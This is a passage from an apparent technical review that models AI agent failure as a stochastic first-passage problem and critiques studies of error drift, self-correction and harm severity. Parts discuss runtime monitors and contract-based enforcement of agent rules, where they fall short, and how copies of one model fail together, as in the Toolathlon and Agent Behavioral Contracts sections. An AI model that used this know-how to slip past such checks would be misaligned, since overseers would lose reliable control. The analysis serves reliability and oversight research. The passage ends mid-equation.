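Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, also tested exponential decay in human time, using problems from Project Euler, a website that publishes mathematical problems for people to solve with the help of a computer. The data cover 50 problems and 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations. They defined the human time for each problem as the geometric mean of the five fastest solve times, counted from when the problem was published.

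For each configuration, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time into six groups and fitted an exponential curve that starts at 100% success. Across the 22 configurations with enough data, the curve accounted for a median of 92% of the variation between groups ($R^2 = 0.92$). The fit was almost perfect for GPT-5.4 ($R^2 = 0.994$) and poor for GPT-5.1 ($R^2 = 0.47$). They acknowledge that six points are few, and GPT-5.4's half-life ranged from 3.8 to 5.0 hours depending on the number of groups. They also had to drop any group in which a model solved nothing, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Dropping these groups can hide a decline faster than exponential.

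They then fitted METR's logistic curve to the same attempts. The two methods gave similar 50% horizons, such as 4.1 and 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4. The longest horizon doubled about every 75 days over the year to March 2026. At that pace, an extra nine of reliability would take about eight months rather than Ord's two years, if the constant-risk ratios held.

The logistic fits suggest that risk per step is not constant here. Constant risk predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The median ratio is 0.49 across the 17 models without extra agent software, and only GPT-5.4 is below 0.32. Part of the gap comes from the choice of curve, since a logistic curve with the same slope as an exponential at the 50% point has a ratio of $1/e$, or 0.37. But 16 of the 17 models are above that too, which means their success stays high for longer and then drops more steeply than constant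 risk allows. These 16 results are not independent, because the models all faced problems from the same set of 50. On METR's tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet departs from constant risk in the opposite direction, with a ratio of 0.25.

The kind of work may explain some of this difference. Holmes and Schmitt note that a Project Euler problem often depends on one mathematical insight, after which little can go wrong, so it is a poor match for a long chain of risky steps. How human time is measured also matters. For the same set of model answers, GPT-5.4's 50% horizon was 2.7 hours and the ratio was 0.31 when they used only the fastest solver, but 107 hours and 0.16 when they used the 50 fastest.

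## A random walk toward the boundary

On Project Euler, most models' success rates stayed high for longer than constant risk allows and then dropped more steeply. An agent that has to stray some distance before it fails would produce this pattern, because straying takes time. The simplest model of this kind reduces the agent's deviation to one number, $X$, which starts at 0. The run fails when $X$ first reaches a boundary at distance $a$. Until then,

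$$dX = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

Here $W$ is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk. In one step, $X$ moves by the drift $\mu$ plus a normally distributed random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The random amounts are independent. A positive $\mu$ moves the run toward the boundary.

The first passage time then follows the inverse Gaussian distribution. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, give its density and distribution function. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the density and the survival function are

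$$f(t) = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right),$$

$$S(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{a-\mu t}{\sigma\sqrt t}\right) - e^{2a\mu/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\left(\frac{-a-\mu t}{\sigma\sqrt t}\right).$$

The first term of $S(t)$ is the probability that $X$ is below $a$ at time $t$. The second term removes the runs that crossed the boundary earlier and came back. The mean first passage time is $a/\mu$, the same as it would be without randomness.

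The failure times depend only on the ratios $a/\sigma$ and $\mu/\sigma$, so doubling $a$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together leaves them unchanged. A researcher who has only failure times can therefore set $\sigma = 1$, but can't learn how far the agent strays in any natural unit.

### A worked example

With $a = 10$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the mean first passage time is 100 steps. At step 100, half of all walks are below the boundary, but 17% of the total crossed it earlier and returned, so only 33% have survived. The table compares this model with a constant-risk model chosen to give the same survival at 50 steps.

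| Steps | Survival, random walk | Survival, constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Almost no runs fail in the first 10 steps, because a random walk is very unlikely to move 10 units that quickly. The hazard then peaks at about 1.4% per step near step 45, falls slowly to 1.0% at step 200, and approaches a plateau of 0.5%.

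The plateau follows from the exponent in the density:

$$-\frac{(a-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2 t} = -\frac{a^2}{2\sigma^2 t} + \frac{a\mu}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\mu^2 t}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For large $t$, the first term vanishes and the middle term is constant, so the last term sets the decay rate. The long-run hazard is therefore $\mu^2/2\sigma^2$. Doubling the drift halves the mean first passage time but quadruples the long-run hazard.

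The hazard stops rising because of selection. The drift keeps pushing runs toward the boundary, but the runs still going at step 500 are the ones that random movement happened to carry away from it. Aalen and Gjessing show that the survivors' distance $x$ from the boundary settles into a fixed distribution, with density $(\mu^2/\sigma^4)\,x\,e^{-\mu x/\sigma^2}$. Its mean is $2\sigma^2/\mu$, which is 20 here, so long-lived runs are on average twice as far from the boundary as when they began.

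### How the starting distance shapes the hazard

This fixed distribution is called quasi-stationary, because its shape stays the same while the number of survivors shrinks. Aalen and Gjessing found that the shape of the hazard depends on where runs start relative to it. They plotted three cases, which in the units of the worked example correspond to starting distances of 2, 10 and 30. The hazard per step is then:

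| Starting distance | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The hazard always rises to a peak and then falls, approaching 0.5% in all three rows. With a starting distance of 2, the peak comes before step 2, so the hazard appears only to fall, while with a starting distance of 30 it appears only to rise.

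If the starting distances follow the quasi-stationary distribution, the hazard is constant from the first step. A good fit to constant risk therefore doesn't rule out a drift toward the boundary, since the fit could come from a set of tasks that leave agents different amounts of room for error.

A falling hazard is just as ambiguous. The death rate after a heart attack is very high at first and then drops sharply. One explanation is that some patients are much frailer than others and die first. Aalen and Gjessing offer another, in which all the patients start close to the boundary and those who survive the first days move away from it. An agent that begins with an unclear brief might also start close to the boundary.

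More data can distinguish between some of these explanations. If two groups of runs differ only in starting distance, their hazards converge, as in the table. If one group has twice the drift of the other, its hazard settles at four times the other's. So a change that only starts the agent farther from the boundary should reduce early failures but have little effect on the hazard late in long runs, while a change that reduces the drift should lower that hazard too.

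### No drift, and drift away from the boundary

With $\mu = 0$ the survival function becomes

$$S(t) = 2\,\Phi\left(\frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt t}\right)-1 \approx \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi t}} \quad\text{for large } t.$$

For long runs, the survival probability falls as $1/\sqrt t$, so quadrupling the run length only halves it. With $a = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, the survival probability is 0.68 at 100 steps, 0.38 at 400 and 0.20 at 1,600. Every run fails eventually, yet the mean first passage time is infinite because a few runs last extremely long.

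If $\mu$ is negative, the drift carries runs away from the boundary and some never fail. Letting $t$ grow in the formula for $S(t)$ gives the probability of ever failing:

$$\Pr(\tau < \infty) = e^{-2|\mu|a/\sigma^2}.$$

With $a = 10$, $\mu = -0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the probability of ever reaching the boundary is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, and most of those failures come early. Doubling the distance to 20 squares the probability, reducing it to 1.8%. Under a constant drift away from the boundary, an agent gets safer without limit as it works, which seems unrealistic. Mean reversion, a pull back toward a normal level, is more plausible and leads to different results.

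These variants cover a wide range of success curves. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32 under constant risk, 0.28 for a random walk without drift, and 0.49 for the worked example, which happens to equal the median from Holmes and Schmitt's fits for Project Euler. The ratio approaches 1 when the drift is strong compared with the diffusion. A slight drift away from the boundary lowers it to 0.25, the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's tasks. Since adjusting $\mu$ can match any of these ratios, a match is very weak evidence for the model. Stronger evidence would have to come from what agents do during a run.

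### Errors that amplify themselves

In the random walk, an error of a given size has the same effect wherever the run is. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, propose instead that a language model's reasoning magnifies the errors it already contains, because each step takes the previous one as input. Reduced to one dimension, their model is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \rho\,\delta_t + \xi_t,$$

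where $\delta_t$ is the deviation from correct reasoning, $\xi_t$ is fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho > 1$ is the amplification. Noise from $j$ steps ago has grown by a factor $\rho^j$, so the variance after $N$ steps is a geometric series:

$$\text{Var}(\delta_N) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\rho^{2N}-1}{\rho^2-1}.$$

Li and colleagues set this equal to the largest variance the task tolerates, $\Psi$, and solve for the number of steps:

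$$N^* = \frac{\ln\left(1+\Psi(\rho^2-1)/\sigma^2\right)}{2\ln\rho}.$$

The usable length grows only with the logarithm of the tolerance. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and errors grow by 10.5% a step ($\rho = 1.105$). If the task tolerates a typical deviation of 10, then $\Psi = 100$ and $N^*$ is 16 steps. A tolerance ten times as wide raises $N^*$ only to 39 steps. Without amplification, the same two tolerances would allow 100 and 10,000 steps. $N^*$ is the step at which the average squared error reaches the limit. Individual runs cross the limit before or after that step, so $N^*$ is not a first passage time.

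Li and colleagues assume that errors grow but do not measure the growth rate. To calibrate their method, they took 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and marked the first wrong step in each solution by hand. They then labelled errors as shrinking at every step before it and growing at every step from it onward. The formula for $N^*$ requires growth, so under this labelling it would not apply to the part of the run where the reasoning is correct.

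As evidence for a limit, the paper reports that success on Omni-MATH fell below 10% once solutions were longer than about 20 steps. But harder problems also need longer solutions, so difficulty could explain the same fall. The paper's scores are also hard to reconcile. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Llama 3 70B scores 12.5% on Omni-MATH in the main comparison, while Llama 3.1 70B scores 76.8% in the comparison across models. The paper's method, Halo, summarises the valid progress and clears the rest of the history when uncertainty builds up. It adds 30 points to the first score and 7 to the second.

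### Off-path steps in recorded runs

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for self-reinforcing errors in real agent runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in 32 applications such as Gmail, Notion and BigQuery. The tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average, and each of 22 models attempted each task three times. Among the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete runs, all three runs failed in 65.0% and all three succeeded in 12.5%. The remaining 515 combinations had mixed results. Lee compared the successful and failed runs within each of these 515 combinations to hold the model and task fixed.

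For each task, Lee counted a tool as on-path if more than half of the successful runs by other model families used it. A run's adherence is the number of on-path tools it used, divided by the number of tools that are on-path or used in the run. If a task has three on-path tools and a run uses all three plus two others, its adherence is 3/5, or 0.6.

Adherence was on average 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.077. The difference is modest, since successful runs scored higher in only 59.8% of the combinations. Lee then measured the gap at several points in the run, using a slightly smaller sample.

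| Share of run completed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence gap | −0.002 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

Only the gaps at 75% and 100% are statistically significant. Lee concludes that failing runs move off the path gradually and that no single early mistake decides the outcome. But the gap hardly changes between 25% and 75%, and most of it appears in the last quarter. By then a failing agent may be trying unusual tools because the usual ones have not worked, so low adherence may be a result of failure.

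Lee's example also looks more like a single mistake than a random walk. GLM-4.6 had to create a GitHub milestone from structured data, which involved writing a file, and its successful run took six calls. A failed run made the same first five calls, fetched a web page in the wrong format on the sixth, and then made 32 more off-path calls without writing the file.

### Is the 22.7-point effect a drift?

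Lee found that a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path when the previous call was off-path than when it was on-path. The estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and allows each run its own average rate of off-path calls. The effect was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 in successful ones. Lee calls this effect a "precise drift coefficient" for a random walk.

But the 22.7 points are not an average movement per step, as $\mu$ is. They measure how strongly one call depends on the call before. Lee gives a baseline off-path rate of 18.1%. If that is the rate after an on-path call, the rate after an off-path call is 40.8%, and the overall share $q$ of off-path calls settles where

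$$q = 0.181 + 0.227\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \approx 0.234.$$

A single off-path call raises the probability that the next call is off-path by 22.7 percentage points. The increase is $0.227^2$, or 5.2 points, for the second call after it and 1.2 points for the third. Successive steps are correlated, but the correlation fades within a few calls and does not by itself push a run further and further off the path.

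The total number of off-path calls so far does have a drift. It rises by 0.234 per call on average, compared with 0.181 if one call had no effect on the next. The correlation between calls also makes the total spread out faster between runs, with a variance about 1.6 times that of independent calls at the same rate. In a first passage model, Lee's coefficient would therefore add a little to the drift and considerably more to the diffusion.

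However, there is no evidence in the data that a run fails when this total reaches a fixed boundary. How early a run made its first off-path call had no relation to whether it succeeded ($r = -0.02$). The adherence gap was also smaller on longer tasks, where a steady drift would have had more time to widen it. Lee attributes this to longer tasks giving agents more chances to recover.

Some of the correlation may have causes other than compounding errors. Agents retried the same tool after about 47% of tool errors, and retrying an off-path tool counts as another off-path call. An agent that reads five files with an unusual but suitable tool also makes five off-path calls in a row.

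Lee estimates the benefit of a monitor that checks adherence three quarters of the way through a run and restarts the lowest third of runs. Success among the restarted runs would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 points. Lee calculated this figure without restarting any runs, by assuming that a restarted run would match the adherence of the same model's successful runs on that task. But a plain restart is another attempt, and by Lee's counts 49.4% of all attempts in the mixed combinations succeeded, which suggests a gain of about 4.5 points. In practice, a monitor also could not identify the mixed combinations in advance or detect when a run is three quarters done.

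### Systematic and random error across runs

Drift and diffusion can also be told apart by repeating the same task many times, since drift moves all the runs the same way and diffusion scatters them. For a random walk with no boundary, the average squared deviation at time $t$ is $\mu^2t^2 + \sigma^2t$. The first part is systematic and the second is random, so the random share is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\mu^2 t}.$$

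It falls from 80% at 25 steps to 50% at 100 and 20% at 400 in the worked example. If agents had a common drift toward failure, their errors should become more alike as runs get longer.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found the opposite. They asked models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini the same questions at least 30 times each and split the error into bias (the systematic part) and variance (the random part). The tasks included science questions, software bug fixes and questions about safety-related behaviour. The random share of the error, which they call error-incoherence, rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and on the longest problems most of the error was random. In a summary of the work, they call this their most robust finding.

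The random share can rise in a random walk that has no drift but starts with a systematic error. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, the walk starts at a fixed offset $b$, and the random share after $t$ steps is $\sigma^2t/(b^2+\sigma^2t)$. With $b = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the share grows from 50% at 25 steps to 80% at 100.

Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the random share was clearly higher in the longer half. A LessWrong forum post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that this could be a property of the questions, because a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one, whichever model writes it.

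The measure itself is a bigger problem for reading these results as drift and diffusion. For the software tasks, the error is the share of tests that the agent's code fails. If a test passes with probability $p$, the total error is $1-p$, the systematic part is $(1-p)^2$ and the random part is $p(1-p)$. The random share is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p,$$

which is simply the pass rate. A test that passes in 27 of 30 runs has a random share of 90%, and one that passes in 3 of 30 has a share of 10%, whatever the agent did during those runs. Over many tests, the share is high when the failures come mostly from tests that the agent often passes. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, makes the related objection that a model with almost no error at all can still score as highly incoherent.

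In a reply to RobertM, one of the paper's authors agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and said the study had not examined whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. Lee's 22.7 points measure one such correlation. The two results are compatible because an agent's off-path calls can come in short bursts within a run while its failures differ from one run to the next. Neither result requires a steady drift toward the boundary.

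## Self-correction and rare escape

A random walk keeps every deviation until chance happens to undo it. Agents often do better than that, because they rerun failing tests, reread their instructions and retry tool calls. The simplest model that includes correction is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

Here $D$ is the size of the deviation, $\alpha$ is a constant push away from correct behaviour, $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction, and $\sigma\,dW$ is the same random movement as in a random walk. The correction is proportional to $D$ and balances the push at $D = \alpha/\gamma$.

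A run that starts at $D_0$ has the average deviation

$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma} + \left(D_0 - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\right)e^{-\gamma t},$$

and its variance rises toward $\sigma^2/2\gamma$. Both settle after a few multiples of $1/\gamma$. From then on, $D$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\alpha/\gamma$ and variance $\sigma^2/2\gamma$. In a random walk, by contrast, the variance grows without limit.

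### A bounded average does not prevent failure

Every path of this process eventually crosses any fixed level. If we divide a long run into intervals long enough that the value at the start of each has little effect on the value at its end, each interval has about the same chance $p$ of containing a crossing. This chance may be tiny, but it is above zero because a normal distribution has no upper limit. The chance of no crossing in $n$ intervals is about $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

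The mean wait depends mainly on how far the boundary $L$ lies from the average, measured in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{L-\alpha/\gamma}{\sigma/\sqrt{2\gamma}}.$$

For a run that starts at the average, the mean first passage time is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{\gamma}\int_0^z e^{u^2/2}\,\Phi(u)\,du \;\approx\; \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{z^2/2}}{\gamma z}.$$

The approximation holds for large $z$, where nearly all of the integral comes from values of $u$ close to $z$.

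With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and a boundary at 1, the average deviation is 0.5. If $\sigma = 0.2$, the boundary is 3.5 standard deviations away and the approximation gives a mean wait of about 370 time units (the exact integral gives 408). If $\sigma = 0.1$, the boundary is 7.1 standard deviations away and the mean wait is about 26 billion time units. Halving the noise leaves the average deviation unchanged but makes the mean wait about 70 million times longer.

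This sensitivity makes long forecasts unreliable. If the true $\sigma$ is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the wait is about 70 times shorter. The forecast also assumes that the noise is normal out to seven standard deviations, which no feasible number of runs can confirm. If an agent misreads an instruction and jumps straight across the boundary once every 10,000 time units on average, the mean wait is about 10,000 time units, however strongly the agent corrects small errors.

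### Kramers' escape

Kramers' formula for a particle escaping from a well covers valleys of many shapes. If $U(x)$ is the height of the landscape at position $x$, the drift is $-U'(x)$, which points downhill. For a rim that rises $\Delta U$ above the valley floor, the mean escape time is approximately

$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{U''(\text{floor})\,|U''(\text{rim})|}}\;e^{2\Delta U/\sigma^2}.$$

The second derivatives measure how sharply the floor and the rim curve. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the landscape is a parabola, $U = \tfrac12\gamma(D-\alpha/\gamma)^2$. Using the boundary's height as $\Delta U$ in $2\Delta U/\sigma^2$ gives $z^2/2$, the exponent in the earlier formula.

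The two models differ in what happens after the crossing. In Kramers' model, the ground slopes away beyond the rim, so the particle seldom returns. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the pull back gets stronger with distance, so the run soon returns. This makes it a natural model for harm that a brief deviation can cause, such as leaking private data. Kramers' model better fits an agent that settles into a wrong plan and stays there.

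In both models the hazard is nearly constant once the run has settled. In the example with $\sigma = 0.2$, it starts close to zero, rises within a few time units to about 0.25% per unit, and stays there. The correlation between deviations five time units apart is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, while the mean wait before escape is 408 time units. Before escaping, a typical run therefore goes through dozens of nearly independent periods, each with the same small chance of escape.

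Failure times alone cannot distinguish an agent that never corrects errors from one that corrects almost all of them, because both produce an exponential survival curve. Varying the noise in an experiment could distinguish them. If every random slip is fatal, halving the rate of slips doubles the mean time to failure, but if the agent corrects errors, a modest cut in $\sigma$ can make that time many times longer.

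*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measured this kind of escape in two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Here the valley is itself a failure, a loop in which the model repeats the same text, and escape is the recovery. A language model gives each possible next token a score and samples tokens with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$, where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. If the repeated token's score exceeds the next-highest score by $\Delta$, the chance of leaving the loop at the next token is about $e^{-\Delta/T}$. For $\Delta = 5$, this chance is 0.7% at $T = 1$ and 0.005% at $T = 0.5$. Leaving within $N$ tokens requires $Ne^{-\Delta/T}$ to be around 1, or $T \approx \Delta/\ln N$, which matches the paper's finding that the necessary temperature falls as $1/\ln N$.

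The exponential form follows from the sampling rule, so the more informative result is that the lead grows while the loop continues and then levels off. Escape becomes less likely as the lead grows, whereas the valley in Kramers' model has a fixed depth. Farid also tried three controllers, one that raised the temperature, one that adjusted it by feedback and one that rolled the text back. They removed exact loops but produced no more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

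### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck equation to agents. A contract is a list of rules that software checks at every turn. Breaking a "hard" rule is a breach, but an agent may break a "soft" rule if it recovers within a set number of steps. When the agent breaks a soft rule, the software prompts the model again with a correction. The deviation score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the weighted share of broken rules with the distance between the agent's recent actions and a reference. In the equation, $\alpha$ is the agent's natural tendency to deviate and $\gamma$ is the strength of enforcement.

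The paper's main theorem is standard mathematics for this process. It gives the average $\alpha/\gamma$, which is below 1 if $\gamma > \alpha$. But the score can never exceed 1, so this condition alone promises little. The theorem also limits the chance of being more than $\eta$ above the average:

$$\Pr\left(D > \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}+\eta\right) \le e^{-\gamma\eta^2/\sigma^2}.$$

This bound applies only to a single moment. In the example with $\sigma = 0.2$, the chance of being above the boundary at any given moment is at most 0.19%, but the chance of crossing it at least once in 1,000 time units is about 91%.

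The paper's design rule has the same limitation. It chooses $\gamma$ so that the score stays below a limit with a stated probability. For $\alpha = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.2$, a limit of 1 and a probability of 99%, the rule gives $\gamma = 0.91$. An agent with these values would first cross the limit after about 105 time units on average.

Bhardwaj also argues that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability $q$ and recovers from a violation with probability $r$. Without recovery, the chance of complying for $T$ steps is $q^T$. With recovery, it is at least $1-T(1-q)(1-r)$. For $q = 0.99$, $r = 0.95$ and 100 steps, the two figures are 37% and 95%. But the linear expression is only a lower bound. Under the same independence assumptions, the exact probability is

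$$\bigl(1-(1-q)(1-r)\bigr)^T = 0.9995^T,$$

which is still exponential. At 2,000 steps it is back to 37%. Recovery has divided the hazard by 20 without changing the shape of the curve.

To test the model, Bhardwaj ran four language models as financial advisers in 12-turn sessions. Each language model completed 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without, and GPT-4o-mini checked 12 rules at every turn. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck average changes fastest at the start and then flattens, but the observed scores changed slowly at first and faster later. GPT-5.2 stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by turn 12, and the other models also rose in the second half. All scores stayed below 0.27, but where scores were still rising when the sessions ended, the data cannot show where they would level off.

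The sessions without a contract have no deviation score, so they cannot be used to test whether enforcement kept the deviation down. Both sets of sessions do have counts of soft violations, and GPT-5.2 averaged 15.7 per session with a contract and 0.03 without one. Bhardwaj explains the difference by saying that contracts make existing violations visible. But the same evaluator checked both sets against the same rules, so it should have found such violations in both.

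Another experiment switched off the recovery step. In the equation, that should lower $\gamma$ and raise the average deviation. But for each of the four models, the average was identical to three decimals with and without recovery (0.084 for GPT-5.2, for example). Separate sessions of randomly sampled text would rarely agree so closely, so the figures may reflect how the software calculates the score. Either way, they don't support interpreting $\gamma$ as the strength of enforcement.

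*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) keeps the equation and the single-moment bound but tests a different assumption. The first paper multiplied the reliabilities of agents that work in sequence, which requires them to fail independently once the handoff between them succeeds. The new experiment covered 18,000 two-agent missions, 6,000 of them with two copies of the same model. In those 6,000, one copy failed 39% of the time and the other 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one failed, both did in 90% of cases.

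Using a different model for one of the agents weakened this association, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not reliably weaken it further. The second paper therefore replaces the multiplication with a guarantee that does not assume independence. Its result also matters for self-correction, because a second copy of the same model will probably be worst at correcting the first on the tasks where the first goes wrong.

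### A regression test for correction

A researcher can test for correction without accepting the whole Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, consider agents that write lessons from earlier attempts into a shared memory. Let $V_t$ be the agents' shortfall from the best achievable performance. In the simplest version of their model, good lessons remove a share $\gamma$ of the shortfall at each update and bad lessons add an amount $\nu$:

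$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}\mid \text{history}] = (1-\gamma)V_t + \nu.$$

The average shortfall settles at $\nu/\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.05$, it settles at 0.25, however many lessons the agents write.

Chen and colleagues propose regressing the next error on the current one. The slope estimates $1-\gamma$ and the intercept estimates $\nu$. A slope of 1 means no correction, as in a random walk, and a slope between 0 and 1 means partial correction. A slope of 0 means the current error does not help predict the next.

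Measurement noise can look like correction in this test. If each run has its own fixed error and noise makes up a fifth of the variance in the measurements, the slope is 0.8 without any correction. Comparing errors two steps apart distinguishes the two cases, because real correction with $\gamma = 0.2$ gives a slope of $0.8^2 = 0.64$, while a fixed error measured with noise gives 0.8 again.

The paper's main experiments measure a different process, in which agents keep a lesson only if an external check shows it reduces the error. In those tests, the final error was 0.65 without lessons, 0.42 when agents kept every lesson, and 0.14 with the external check. This ordering fits a lower $\nu$, but the main text gives no slope for agents that keep every lesson.

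### Does "Drift No More?" show a restoring force?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) ran essentially this regression on conversations in *Drift No More?*. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a more casual style over eight turns. In the other, models played customers with a fixed goal in τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations.

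The divergence did not keep growing in either task. In τ-bench it averaged 5.8 to 6.9 for the three models, and reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it by 6% to 12%. The reminders also raised a language model judge's average ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile, from between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5 to between 3.3 and 3.4. But a stable rating below 3 may already be outside the acceptable region, in which case stability means only that the failure does not get worse.

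Dongre and colleagues regressed the change in divergence from one turn to the next on its current value to show that a force pulls the divergence back. The slope $b$ is one less than the slope in Chen and colleagues' test, so $1+b$ is the share of a deviation that persists to the next turn.

| Model | Condition | Slope $b$ | Persistence $1+b$ | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no reminders | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
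| GPT-4.1 | reminders | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no reminders | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no reminders | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Independent random numbers would also produce negative slopes like those that Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force, because a high value tends to precede a lower one. Such numbers give a slope of −1 and an $R^2$ of one half, and the reported $R^2$ is 0.494 for both GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders. For these two models, the divergence at one turn seems to be almost no help in predicting the divergence at the next. Errors show no sign of accumulating, but there is also no lasting deviation for a restoring force to correct.

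The last row of the table reports a persistence of −1.44, which is impossible for a stable process because each deviation would change sign and grow by 44% every turn. The likely cause is the small sample. The reported rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, as they must be with seven data points, so each regression probably used only the seven changes between eight turns. The claim that reminders consistently lower the equilibrium fails for Llama 3.1 70B, whose estimate rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

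Unlike the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the theory in the paper assumes that the noise at each turn never exceeds a limit $\epsilon$. If a share $\lambda$ of each deviation persists to the next turn, a settled run stays within $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ of equilibrium and never crosses a boundary beyond that distance. With normally distributed noise, the run always crosses such a boundary eventually. Eight turns are too few to show which assumption is right.

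### Carson's severity equation

Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, explicitly treats harm as a first passage problem. The state is a severity $x$ between 0 and 1, such as how toxic or biased a model's reasoning has become, and the run fails when $x$ first reaches a threshold $x_{\text{harm}}$. Severity follows $dx = \mu(x)\,dt + \sigma(x)\,dW$, with drift

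$$\mu(x) = \alpha x(1-x) - \beta x^2 + \gamma.$$

The first term makes existing severity feed on itself, and the second represents the restraining effect of safety training. Here $\gamma$ is a small constant push upward, not the strength of correction. The noise $\sigma(x)$ grows with severity. If $m(x)$ is the mean time to reach the threshold from severity $x$, it satisfies

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2(x)\,m''(x) + \mu(x)\,m'(x) = -1, \qquad m(x_{\text{harm}}) = 0,$$

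together with a condition that keeps $x$ from going below zero.

Carson claims that the system changes character at $\alpha = \beta$. Below that point severity supposedly returns to near zero, and above it severity runs away once it passes $(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)$. The equation does not behave this way. Setting the drift to zero gives a quadratic whose only positive solution is

$$x^* = \frac{\alpha+\sqrt{\alpha^2+4\gamma(\alpha+\beta)}}{2(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

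The drift is positive below $x^*$ and negative above it, so $x^*$ is stable. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, $x^*$ moves from 0.48 to 0.51 to 0.53 as $\alpha$ goes from 0.9 to 1 to 1.1, with no qualitative change at $\alpha = \beta$. With $\alpha = 2$, Carson's threshold is at 1/3, but the drift there is 0.34 rather than zero, so severity rises past the threshold and settles at 0.67. The long-run distribution also has a single peak at the noise levels used in the paper's figure.

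The failure time changes sharply when $x^*$ passes the harm threshold $x_{\text{harm}}$. Failure requires a rare escape against the drift until $x^*$ passes the threshold, after which the drift carries the run to failure. Where this change happens depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. For a threshold of 0.8, it happens near $\alpha = 4\beta$.

A different drift would produce a real transition. If the restraint were $-\beta x$ instead of $-\beta x^2$ and there were no constant push, severity would return to zero for $\alpha < \beta$ and settle at $(\alpha-\beta)/\alpha$ for $\alpha > \beta$. That is a true transition at $\alpha = \beta$, though a gradual one. Runaway severity requires two stable points with an unstable one between them. One example is

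$$\mu(x) = \alpha x^2(1-x) - \beta x,$$

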